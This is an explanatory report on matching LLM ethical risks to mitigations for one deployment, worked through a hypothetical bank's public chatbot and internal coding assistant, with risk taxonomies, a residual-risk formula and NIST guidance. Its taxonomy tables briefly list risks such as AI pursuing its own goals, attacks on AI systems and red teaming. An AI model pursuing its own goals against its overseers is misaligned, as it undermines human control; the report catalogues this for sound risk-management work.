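# Matching the Ethical Risks of Large Language Models to Mitigations for a Particular Deployment

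## Risk, mitigation and deployment context

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Some LLMs also use tools to search a database, run code or send an email. Banks, clinics and public offices build LLMs into chatbots for the public and software for their own staff. These models can state falsehoods, treat groups of people unequally, reveal private data or help a fraudster. Researchers call these dangers the ethical risks of LLMs, and have compiled long catalogues of them and of mitigations, the measures that reduce them. The catalogues cover deployments in general, so a bank has to work out which risks apply to its own deployment, which mitigations would reduce them there, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

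Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from safety engineering and is older than the models.

### From hazard to harm

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines *harm* as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. That definition is narrow for a chatbot. OPSS, the United Kingdom's product safety office, also counts mental, social and economic damage. The wider sense is more useful here, so *harm* in this report means damage to a person, a group, an organisation or a society.

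A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In an LLM, it is a property or behaviour of the system, such as a tendency to state falsehoods fluently. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anybody. It causes harm only if somebody is exposed to it, something goes wrong, and nobody catches the error in time.

Kennesaw State University's *Large Language Model Usage* (2024) gives the example of a cook who has run out of an ingredient and asks a model for a substitute. The hazard is that the model sometimes gets facts wrong. If it names something unsuitable and the cook puts it in a casserole, the harm is that whoever eats the casserole may fall ill. A diner outside a closed restaurant might ask the same model for another place to eat. The model may invent a name just as easily, but the diner looks it up, finds nothing and tries again. The hazard and the form of the request are the same in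 both cases, but the error can make someone ill only in the first.

*Risk* is a possible harm, weighed by its probability and severity. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines it similarly (European Commission, *Article 3*). In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applies the distinction between hazard and risk to a language model. The hazard is that the model completes text in ways that favour some groups and hurt others. Khlaaf turns this hazard into a risk by grading its severity as "critical", because discrimination or incitement may injure several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

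Other communities define risk differently. The international standard ISO 31073 defines it in terms of effects, good or bad, on an organisation's objectives. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that the AI Act concerns harm to fundamental rights, health and safety. A bank that uses the ISO definition for its risk records can list bad publicity and lost revenue but leave out the customer who received a wrong answer and never complained.

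A *mitigation* is an action that lowers the probability or severity of a harm, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation. ISO/IEC rank safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For a bank's chatbot, the first choice might be to give the model no ability to move money. The second might be to add a *guardrail*, a filter that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks some of them, and the third might be to print a warning under the chat window.

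Two organisations usually share this work. The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* uses it in a product or service. The AI Act calls the developer the "provider", a term that also covers a company that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name, so a bank with its own branded chatbot may hold both roles. Developers often have no information about how customers will use a system, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the American standards institute's framework for AI risk. Deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not foresee.

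### The parts of a deployment context

An engineer can find hazards by examining a model and its components, but *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk depends on the application, because both the probability and the severity of harm do. Khlaaf similarly criticizes efforts to collect every possible harm of machine learning, because they don't establish how a harm arises in a given domain or how probable it is there. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a practice from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify the conditions under which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets, and a general-purpose model likewise needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

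For an LLM those conditions make up the *deployment context*, which has six parts.

The *task* is what the organisation uses the model for, including what happens to the output afterwards. Writing a summary for a clerk to skim is a different task from writing one that will be used to settle an insurance claim. The *users* are the people who type the prompts. Some will use the model in ways nobody intended, and the AI Act's category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers a customer pasting a relative's bank statement into the chat.

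The *affected people* may never use the system. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) discusses a publicly owned railway that wants software to rank job applicants, with a chatbot that its personnel staff can use to explore the candidates. The staff are the users, but the system also affects the applicants, who could miss out on a job, and passengers, because the posts are safety-critical.

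Sector rules and jurisdiction can make an ordinary answer unlawful. American brokers, for instance, must keep client communications fair and balanced. Gehrmann and colleagues note that one general chatbot benchmark accepts financial advice if it includes a disclaimer, though a disclaimer may not be enough to meet the rules for a regulated firm.

*Data and tool access* determines how far the effects of an error can reach. For high-volume customer support, *RADE* (2026) draws the decisive line between generating text and having the authority to act. A chatbot that gets the refund policy wrong may pay out money if it has access to the payment system, rather than just giving a wrong answer. For a clinic, the same analysis emphasizes that a model running entirely on local machines protects privacy well but still endangers patients if its medical evidence is out of date.

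Human checking is the easiest part to overstate on paper. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes it in terms of the system's level of autonomy and the duties, reporting lines and procedures of the people around the system. At the railway, a person makes every hiring decision, but the ranking determines which applications that person sees first, and a reviewer with too many files may take the names at the top. Khlaaf lists nine roles that "a human is in the loop" could describe, including somebody who corrects outputs, slows the process down or takes the blame.

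A *use case*, the written description of what a system is for and who will use it, covers only some of this. Incentives, informal workarounds and time pressure seldom appear in documents, and Holmes and colleagues expect that finding them will usually require talking to the staff.

### One model, two assistants

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank licenses one model and uses it both as an assistant on its public website and as a coding assistant for its software engineers.

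| Part of the context | Public assistant | Internal coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers questions about accounts, fees and loans | Writes and edits the bank's software |
| Users | Anyone with a browser, including people in debt and fraudsters | A few hundred trained engineers |
| Affected people | Customers, and anyone they mention in the chat | Customers whose payments run on the code |
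| Rules and jurisdiction | Consumer, financial and privacy law wherever the customers live | Information security rules and software licences |
| Data and tools | Account records, perhaps the power to issue refunds | Source code, perhaps passwords to live systems |
| Human checking | None before the customer reads the answer | Code review and automated tests before release |

The model has the same hazards on the bank's website and in the coding tool, such as inventing facts. On the website, it might describe a fee waiver that the bank does not offer, and a customer may plan around it. In the coding tool, it might call a software function that does not exist, so the program fails its tests and frustrates an engineer.

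The coding assistant can do serious harm even if its risk of bias is low. *LLM Bias*, a British government guide for engineering teams, starts public-facing systems at high risk and internal tools such as code assistants at low risk, and it attaches different mitigations to each level. This scale measures bias, but the serious danger in the coding tool is probably a security flaw that passes review and exposes every account at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that the model developer Cohere counts insecure code among the harms of ordinary, non-malicious use. A bank that applied the "low" bias rating to every other risk would give the coding assistant too little protection.

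The public assistant shows how much a risk rating depends on what it is for. The British guide rates a customer service chatbot as high risk. *Risk levels*, an explanation of the AI Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, classes such chatbots as presenting no particular risks and subject to minimal rules, such as a duty of transparency. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because one guides engineering effort and the other explains legal obligations. But a bank that read only *Risk levels* might do very little to mitigate its chatbot's risks.

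The setting also changes what a mitigation can achieve. An employer can train its engineers and make code review compulsory, but it can't impose such requirements on the public. This is why ISO/IEC observe that risks are often easier to control in a workplace than in a home or a public place. Teaching users to check the output is therefore a realistic mitigation for the coding assistant, but is unlikely to achieve much for the website.

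### Relevance, transfer and acceptability

Matching a risk to a mitigation for one deployment involves three judgements, and they need different evidence.

*Relevance* is whether a listed risk applies to this use case. Establishing it requires tracing a plausible path from the hazard to a harm, given the deployment's users and tools. For example, unsuitable investment advice could harm users of the bank's website but is unlikely to harm users of its coding tool.

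*Transfer* is whether a mitigation that works in one setting also works in another. Finding out requires a test in the new setting. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that a team in Singapore's government technology agency ran the same safety tests on two public-facing chatbots, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones that applied known attack methods to the basic prompts. The chatbots responded notably differently, which the team attributed to their configuration and context. The pilot compared whole applications, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one safeguard, but it suggests that a good result on one chatbot is weak evidence about another.

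Residual risk is *acceptable* if it is low enough, which test results alone cannot determine. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk in terms of society's current values. According to OPSS, deciding about a risk after measuring it involves policy, including how the public perceives the danger. NIST consider the tolerable level specific to the use case and leave it to organisations, regulators and communities. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the law requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The article sets no numerical threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is also no established mechanism for checking the risks that developers decide to accept before a release.

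A spreadsheet that pairs every risk with a mitigation can look finished when its author has made only the judgement about relevance.

### Residual risk as a sum

A short formula keeps the three judgements in their places:

Residual risk = Σ p(1 − e)s

The sum includes only the relevant risks. For each one, p is the probability of the harm without mitigation, s is its severity, and e is the share of the harm that the mitigation prevents, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If a harm can happen many times, the expected number of cases replaces p. The legal and engineering definitions describe risk only as a "combination" of probability and severity; multiplying them is a common choice, which Khlaaf also makes. Transfer is a judgement about e. Judging acceptability means comparing the total with a limit set outside the formula.

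The figures in this example are invented. The bank's public assistant has 500 risky conversations a month, meaning conversations that would end in harm if nothing intervened. The vendor of a filter reports that it prevents 90 per cent of such harm, so e would be 0.9 and 50 harmful conversations would remain. But the vendor tested the filter on abusive messages, and the dangerous messages in this deployment are polite questions about loans, which look nothing like them. Here e is only 0.3, so 350 harmful conversations remain, seven times as many as the vendor's figure implies.

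The bank has to account for severity when it adds different harms together. If each harmful conversation costs a customer £40, the monthly residual harm is £2,000 using the vendor's figure and £14,000 using the true one. An unmitigated data leak that would do £5 million of damage, with a one in a thousand chance of happening each month, adds £5,000. If the chance is really one in a hundred, the leak adds £50,000, which is more than the rest of the sum.

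Adding up risks requires a common unit for severity, and there is no obvious way to measure the harm of a discriminatory answer in such a unit. A total also hides who bears the harm and can treat a thousand small annoyances as equal to one ruined customer. This is a good reason for the AI Act to require that the risk from each hazard be acceptable, as well as the overall risk. Mitigations also interact, so lowering one risk can raise another. For example, a filter that blocks every question about debt prevents bad advice on debt but turns away the people who most need help.

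### Why p, s and e are seldom known

Makers of mechanical parts can measure and publish how often a part fails. Software failures result from design rather than random wear. Even the design of an LLM is little help in predicting its failures because, according to Khlaaf, it determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood as an open problem. Records of actual use could provide an estimate of this likelihood, p, but a new deployment has none, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic data on the prevalence or severity of most AI-related harms.

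The severity of an error depends on the user. A wrong answer about an overdraft fee can annoy one customer and cause another to miss a rent payment, and the bank may never hear from either.

Most of the available evidence on e comes from tests outside the deployment, and NIST caution that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Tests of guardrails usually report precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. Gehrmann and colleagues show why a deployer needs both. If one query in 10,000 is malicious and the filter flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one, even with perfect recall. Its precision is then about 1 per cent, which is too low for a bank to keep using it.

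Recall also differs from e. A filter may catch nine harmful messages in ten but miss the one that costs a customer their savings, or it may block an answer that the customer then gets by rephrasing the question.

Where data are missing, OPSS recommend using expert judgement and recording the reasons and the uncertainty beside the estimate. For the invented bank, two members of staff might read a sample of conversations and record that e lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The estimate would then be 200 to 400 harmful conversations a month, and whoever approves the launch has to consider that whole range.

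## What reviews of the literature list as risks

The bank needs a list of possible harms before it can estimate how likely each one is. It can start with the general catalogues, which are often *taxonomies*, meaning catalogues sorted into categories. The compilers decide which documents to read, how to divide their contents into separate risks and which category to put each one in, and these choices affect what the bank finds.

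### The DeepMind taxonomy of 2021

One of the most cited lists comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind and predates ChatGPT. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) describe 21 risks in six areas:

- *Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity*, such as stereotypes, hate speech and poorer answers in some languages
- *Information hazards*, where a model reveals or correctly infers something private or sensitive
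- *Misinformation harms*, including bad medical or legal advice
- *Malicious uses*, such as fraud, disinformation, surveillance and harmful code
- *Human-computer interaction harms*, where people trust a humanlike chatbot too much or tell it too much
- *Automation, access and environmental harms*, such as worse jobs, unequal access and energy use

The team gathered these risks from research in fields such as AI ethics, linguistics and gender studies, from civil society groups, from news reports and from their own experience. They marked each risk as *observed* if people had already documented it, or *anticipated* if its likelihood still needed study. Leaking private information counted as observed, because a chatbot called Lee Luda had already given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Correctly inferring private facts that were never in the training data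 counted as anticipated.

Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depend on specific applications. That was reasonable for a developer, but a bank needs to know about those risks most of all.

### Building a catalogue of catalogues

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the journal *Patterns*, describes a much larger catalogue, with 1,725 entries from 74 existing documents. The catalogue is maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland and was built in four steps: search, extraction, coding and merging.

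The team searched one academic database and seven preprint servers for papers that combined artificial intelligence with words such as "taxonomy" and "risk". They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, for a total of 17,288 records. Two reviewers labelled a sample of these as relevant or irrelevant, and software trained on their labels moved the most promising records to the front of the queue. The reviewers stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, leaving 9,343 unread. With this shortcut, the team almost missed one of four papers they already considered essential. The first version of the software put it several thousand places down the queue, and they found it only by switching to another model.

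This search found 43 documents that qualified. The team kept classifications of AI risk that apply across sectors, and excluded documents that covered a single sector, place or type of risk or were not in English. The team later added 31 more that experts and the public had recommended. Of the 74 documents, 40 came from recommendations and only 21 from the keyword search, so the catalogue partly reflects whom the team knew and who got in touch.

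Extraction meant copying each risk into a database in the source's own words, so two papers that warn about leaked personal data produce two entries. The total also depends on how finely each source divides its subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 produced about 600 entries, while nine added that December produced about 200. The figure of 1,725 is therefore a poor measure of how many different risks exist.

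The team used best-fit framework synthesis to code and merge the entries. They sorted the entries into an existing taxonomy, examined those that did not fit, revised the categories and repeated the process. They started with a 2022 version of the DeepMind taxonomy, which lists ten observed and ten anticipated risks. After the first 100 entries, they found that it did not cover technical failures, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers or failures of governance. They added a seventh area for the safety and limitations of AI systems, and fitted the other subjects into the existing areas. After another 100 entries, they widened the labels to cover AI systems other than language models.

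The revision also removed some distinctions. The DeepMind taxonomy had one entry for spreading false information and another for causing material harm by doing so, with medicine and law as examples. The repository combines them in a single subdomain, so it no longer has the separate entry that best matched a clinic's problem.

### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The finished taxonomy has seven domains. The percentages below are the shares of source documents that mention each subject.

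| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); exposure to toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security (67%) | Compromise of privacy (56%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) |
| Misinformation (47%) | False or misleading information (37%); pollution of the information ecosystem (16%) |
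| Malicious actors and misuse (73%) | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Human-computer interaction (52%) | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (77%) | Centralised power and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); inequality and worse jobs (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) |
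| AI system safety, failures and limitations (78%) | AI pursuing its own goals (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) |

A second taxonomy classifies risks by whether the source presents them as caused by a human or an AI system, intentionally or unintentionally, and before or after deployment.

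Each source document covers between one and 20 of the 24 subdomains, and the median document covers eight. A bank that uses a typical published framework will therefore find about a third of the subjects that the field has raised.

The 74 sources include IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024. IBM publishes the Atlas in the documentation for its watsonx AI platform. AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, draws its categories from government regulations and corporate policies. Slattery and colleagues' coding allows a comparison with the DeepMind taxonomy.

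| Catalogue | Subdomains covered | Some that it covers | Some that it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind taxonomy (2021) | 13 of 24 | False information; fraud; overreliance | Attacks on the AI system; lack of robustness |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | 16 of 24 | False information; unequal performance; lack of transparency | Cyberattacks and weapons; AI pursuing its own goals |
| AIR 2024 | 11 of 24 | All three kinds of malicious use; attacks on the AI system | False information; unequal performance; the whole system safety domain |

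By this coding, AIR 2024 has no heading for a chatbot that invents a fee waiver. The comparison is rough, though, because one coder filed each entry under only its most relevant subdomain. A catalogue can therefore touch on a subject without being counted as covering it. For example, a risk that AIR 2024 treats as deliberate disinformation would not also count as accidental misinformation.

The differences still suggest that a catalogue's origin affects its contents. AIR 2024, drawn from rules and policies, is strongest on misuse, which rules commonly prohibit. IBM's Atlas covers more of the ways a system can disappoint its users.

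### What "privacy" means in different catalogues

Two catalogues may use the same heading for different risks. In the DeepMind taxonomy, privacy risks arise when a model reveals private information that was in its training data or that it can infer. Weidinger and colleagues class these as harms from *true* information, alongside the disclosure of trade secrets and other sensitive facts.

The repository's definition is wider, covering obtaining private information as well as leaking or inferring it, and any unexpected or unauthorised sharing. In one of its examples, Samsung employees disclosed company secrets to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for help with their code. Slattery and colleagues note that other frameworks use "privacy" to mean freedom from government surveillance; the repository lists such surveillance under malicious actors.

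Each definition would lead the bank to check something different. Staff using the DeepMind definition would check what the model had memorised during training, over which the bank has little control. They might never check whether the public assistant, which can read account records, could show one customer another's balance. The repository's definition covers that case, as well as an engineer pasting a live password into the coding assistant. The surveillance definition would matter if the bank began to mine chats for signs that a customer was in financial trouble.

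The catalogues also classify discrimination differently. Weidinger and colleagues give a separate entry to *exclusionary norms*, such as a model defining a family as a married man and woman with children. The repository has no such heading and groups misrepresentation with unfair discrimination. Both catalogues have an entry for unequal performance, which would cover a customer who asks about a loan in Czech and gets a useless reply. Weidinger and colleagues add that a model may serve people worse because of their social class or education, traits that anti-discrimination law often does not protect. This gap in the law may help explain why AIR 2024, which is based on regulation and policy, has no entry under unequal performance in the MIT coding.

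### The case for general catalogues

The confusion over privacy is one reason to use a common reference. If a bank, its vendor and its regulator all refer to the same subdomain, they at least know which problem they are discussing. The subdomain's name is a safer reference than its number, because the repository's website and the *Patterns* paper number fraud and cyberattacks in opposite order. The United States and the European Union have jointly called shared terminologies and taxonomies essential for making their approaches to AI risk work together.

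Common categories also make it easier to compare different kinds of record. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (CSET, 2026) reports that MIT researchers, working with Georgetown University's research centre CSET, have mapped over 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of AI risks. Other researchers have sorted reports of AI incidents under the repository's headings. A risk officer can therefore use the same category to look up fraud in research, governance documents and incident reports.

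The repository's most practical benefit is as a reminder of risks a team might otherwise miss. Neil Thompson, one of its creators, told ITPro, in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, that the group wanted a comprehensive checklist to help them notice when organisations all concentrate on one risk and neglect others of similar importance. Slattery and colleagues recommend going through the 24 subdomains in design reviews. The team building the bank's coding assistant would think of security flaws without help, but the list might prompt them to consider engineers who approve code they no longer read (overreliance) or code that reproduces somebody else's copyrighted work (devaluation of human effort).

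The evidence for these benefits is thin. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, says companies use its work in internal risk assessments and governments use it as a shared reference. This demand doesn't show that teams with the catalogue find more of the risks that matter in their deployment. Slattery and colleagues have also not yet tested whether people outside their team would classify new risks consistently, which a shared vocabulary requires.

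### Frequency in papers and probability in use

The percentages in the repository reflect researchers' interest in each risk and are not a ranking by likelihood. Researchers have good reasons to write about rare catastrophes, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 60 per cent of the source documents, while false or misleading information appears in 37 per cent. Yet the bank's public assistant will surely misstate a fee more often than it will help anyone to build a weapon.

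The documents are also not independent of one another. Three of the 74 are versions of the DeepMind taxonomy or later work by the same lead author, so the taxonomy on which the repository's domains were modelled also adds to the counts within them. Thirty-two documents do not describe their method in detail, and only 12 define risk explicitly. The proportions also shift as the collection grows. When the repository first appeared, ITPro reported that its sources attributed 51 per cent of risks to AI systems and 34 per cent to humans. The figures are now 42 and 38 per cent. The new documents are enough to explain this change, even if the dangers themselves are the same.

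The risks that appear most often in incident reports are very different from those that appear most often in the literature. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appears in 77 per cent of the source documents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* recorded no more than three such incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025. Malicious actors accounted for 35 per cent of all reported incidents, and for 57 per cent of those in 2025. The Initiative classed 329 of the 426 incidents in that domain as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and very few were cyberattacks. Yet far more documents in the literature cover cyberattacks and weapons than fraud. The DeepMind taxonomy had marked fraud as only anticipated, so a deployer who took that label to mean "unlikely" would have been badly misled.

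But the bank can't get its probabilities from incident counts either. The counts cover every kind of AI, and the system purpose with the most incidents is generating deepfake video. The reports are submitted voluntarily, and a language model sorts them into categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative therefore warns of sampling bias and calls the patterns indicative. Slow harms, such as a job becoming a little more monotonous each year, are especially likely to go unreported. Changes in what people choose to report may also affect the counts. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots rose.

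The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps these kinds of evidence apart. Its guidance for AI assistants that use its website directs them to the repository to learn which risks exist, to expert surveys to learn which matter most, and to the incident tracker to find reported harms. None of these sources measures how often a harm will occur in one bank's chatbot.

### Sector duties and the choice of entries

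General risk catalogues leave out sector-specific duties by design. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks tied to particular applications. Slattery and colleagues excluded frameworks for single sectors and advised people in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, to consider a specialised taxonomy.

The omission matters because an answer can break a sector's rules without fitting any general category well. Suppose an American broker's chatbot, asked about an investment fund, accurately lists the fund's gains over five years but doesn't mention its risks. The answer contains no false statement, insult or private data, but it could still breach the broker's duty to keep client communications fair and balanced. A reviewer might stretch the category "false or misleading information" to include it, but only if they already knew the rule. Gehrmann and colleagues wrote a separate taxonomy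 for financial services to cover such duties.

Catalogues also leave the deployer to decide which entries apply. The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how one risk affects another. For its public assistant, the bank might keep about ten of the 24 subdomains, including privacy, false information, fraud, overreliance and unequal performance. It could probably set aside AI welfare and competition between developers, which its choices about a chatbot will hardly affect. Whether multi-agent risks apply would depend on whether the assistant exchanges messages with other AI systems, which the bank cannot learn from the catalogue. Software can suggest entries for a described use. Experts have also ranked the 24 subdomains by the harm they expect, but for society at large rather than for one bank.

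The bank still has to make each remaining entry more specific. "False or misleading information" covers both the wrong opening hours for a branch and the wrong due date for a mortgage payment. To estimate probability and severity, the bank has to describe a particular path to harm. For example, the assistant tells a customer that a mortgage payment is due on the 15th when it is due on the 5th, the customer believes it, and the bank charges a late fee and reports the missed payment to a credit agency.

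## What reviews of the literature list as mitigations

The bank now wants to prevent a specific harm, in which the assistant gives a customer the wrong due date for a mortgage payment and the customer pays late. The bank could connect the assistant to the customer's payment schedule, test its answers about dates before launch, tell customers to confirm dates on their statements, or refund the late fee. Governments and researchers have published hundreds of recommendations like these, but most are for AI in general, so the bank has to work out which ones would help with its problem.

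### A collection of 831 mitigations

For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Several of these researchers had also built the MIT risk taxonomy. This time they started with well-known frameworks, followed up the references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations, rather than searching systematically. The documents include guidance from the American and British governments, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a California bill and several academic papers.

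The team tried extracting the mitigations from the documents with language models, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted entries, so people extracted them instead. The team then tried sorting the mitigations in several ways, including by the risk each one addresses. More entries fitted a scheme that combined the stages of a system's life with a distinction between technical measures and measures aimed at people. The final taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories.

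| Category | Mitigations | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing; data governance; access management; staged deployment; post-deployment monitoring; incident response and recovery |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Board structure and oversight; risk management; conflict of interest protections; whistleblower protection; safety decision frameworks; environmental impact management; societal impact assessment |
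| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | System documentation; risk disclosure; incident reporting; governance disclosure; third-party system access; user rights and recourse |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model and infrastructure security; model alignment; model safety engineering; content safety controls |

The remaining 16 entries fitted none of the categories. Some, such as "safety culture", describe the condition of an organisation and are hard to turn into a task.

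The taxonomy does not sort mitigations by risk, so the bank cannot look up "false information" and find the actions that reduce it. Testing the assistant's answers about dates belongs under testing and auditing, and giving customers a way to reclaim a late fee belongs under user rights and recourse. The bank would have to read all four categories to find both.

### What the shares mean

The counts behind these shares depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice, so they do not show that technical measures are neglected or that they work less well than organisational ones. The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which covers models that produce text, images and other content, supplied 203 entries. A British government paper on the most advanced models supplied 170. Together they account for 45 per cent of the total, while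 the California bill supplied only ten.

One committee's interests can also affect the counts. The working group behind NIST's profile concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents, so the profile includes many suggested actions on these subjects. It makes up almost a quarter of the collection, which probably helps to explain why testing has the most entries of any subcategory, with 127.

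Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a mitigation appears may not reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. Model alignment, which means training a model to follow human values and intentions, has only nine entries, but the bank's assistant relies on it in every conversation. Only five of the 13 documents cover user rights and recourse. For a customer who has already paid a late fee, a quick refund might do more good than any of the 127 entries on testing.

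The labels are also less precise than they look. All 13 documents discuss risk management, but they disagree about what it includes. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26 per cent answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management. "Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, but the term covers many methods, with little agreement on who should do it. If a vendor says it has red-teamed its model, the bank still has to ask who attacked the model, how they did it, and whether they tried questions about mortgages.

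All 13 documents recommend some governance, operational and transparency measures, and 12 also recommend technical ones. A bank that plans only a filter and a better prompt is leaving out whole kinds of measures that these documents agree on.

The collection has more serious limits for a deployer. Saeri and colleagues did not consider mitigations for specific sectors or use cases, and they did not assess how well any mitigation works, what it costs or how it interacts with others. Each entry therefore describes an action but gives no value for *e*, the share of the harm that it prevents in the formula for residual risk. The documents also mainly address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable models, and pay less attention to purchasers, users and affected communities. For example, they give plenty of advice on protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training,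 from theft, which a bank that rents its model can do little to prevent.

### Links between mitigations and risks

Some of the 13 documents state which risks their mitigations address. The mitigation counts below come from adding up the entries for each document.

| Link to risks | Documents | Mitigations in those documents |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7 | 539 |
| Implicit | 2 | 221 |
| None | 4 | 71 |

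The Unified Control Framework, one of the seven documents with explicit links, pairs a system for validating a model's alignment with the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals. The British government paper links mitigations to risks implicitly, by naming the danger within the mitigation, as in "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities". The four documents with no links supplied few mitigations, so most of the 831 come from documents that connect actions to risks in some way. Saeri and colleagues still found that many mitigations do not specify a risk, which makes them harder to choose, implement and evaluate. They call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step.

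A newer edition of a document may also cover fewer of the risks that matter to a deployer. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is one of the four documents without links. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped some subjects from the year before, such as bias, privacy and copyright. A bank that switched to the new edition to stay current would lose coverage of those three subjects, which all matter to its chatbot.

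### One risk in the NIST profile

The American profile has more entries than any other document that explicitly links risks to mitigations. NIST defines 12 risks and tags each suggested action with the ones it addresses. The wrong mortgage date comes under *confabulation*, which means confidently stating false content and which many people call hallucination. NIST attaches this tag to at least 14 actions. The table shows five of them, applied to the bank's public assistant.

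| Suggested action | What the bank could do | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum performance thresholds for approving a launch | Delay the launch until the assistant answers enough date questions correctly | How many errors to accept, and whether a wrong due date counts the same as wrong opening hours |
| Verify the sources and citations in outputs | Check that the payment schedule cited in an answer exists and contains that date | How many answers to check, and how often |
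| Evaluate the system in real-world scenarios | Run a trial with a small group of customers | Who takes part, and who pays if an error costs them money |
| Verify that the system can recover from errors and repair them | Find everyone who received a wrong date and send a correction | How long to keep the chats, and how soon to write to customers |
| Apply and document techniques that explain the model's outputs | Perhaps nothing, because some of these techniques need access to the inside of the model | Whether to ask the vendor for its results |

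At least ten of the 14 actions belong to "Measure", the part of the framework that deals with testing and assessment. They would help the bank find out how often the assistant gets dates wrong, but most would not reduce these errors.

NIST doesn't give a number for the launch threshold, and even a good test result can leave a lot of room for error. Suppose the bank asks the assistant 300 questions about due dates and every answer is right. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence, which is 1 per cent for 300 tests. If customers ask 20,000 such questions a month, as many as 200 could get a wrong answer. To lower that limit to 20, the bank would need 3,000 test answers with no errors. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers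 ask.

The tags can also be misleading. Fact-checking and comparing outputs with known correct answers are obvious ways to catch wrong dates, but NIST tags both actions with "information integrity", a risk that concerns the spread of unreliable information through society, and not with confabulation. It tags testing the instructions given to users with "human-AI configuration", which includes relying too much on a system. A bank that filtered the actions by the confabulation tag would miss all three.

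NIST acknowledges that some actions suit developers but not deployers, and leaves each organisation to decide which apply to its uses. A tag is therefore only a sign that an action relates to a risk. The bank still needs evidence that the action works on questions about mortgages, and somebody has to decide whether 20 wrong dates a month is acceptable.

The profile has not changed since July 2024, although related documents have. NIST states on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page that it is revising the main framework, which dates from 2023. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, which may eventually be useful to banks because the United States counts financial services as critical infrastructure. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile and is adapting its existing security controls to AI systems, according to *NIST Releases Draft Framework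 for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This security work is more relevant to the bank's coding assistant than to wrong mortgage dates.

### Mitigations for particular fields

Academic papers are a better place to look for mitigations in a particular field. Huang, Arora and colleagues, in *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies*, searched six databases in spring 2024 and narrowed 5,013 records to 37 studies. They found two more by checking papers that cited those 37. They sorted the ethical issues in the 39 studies into five dimensions: safety, privacy, bias, transparency and accountability.

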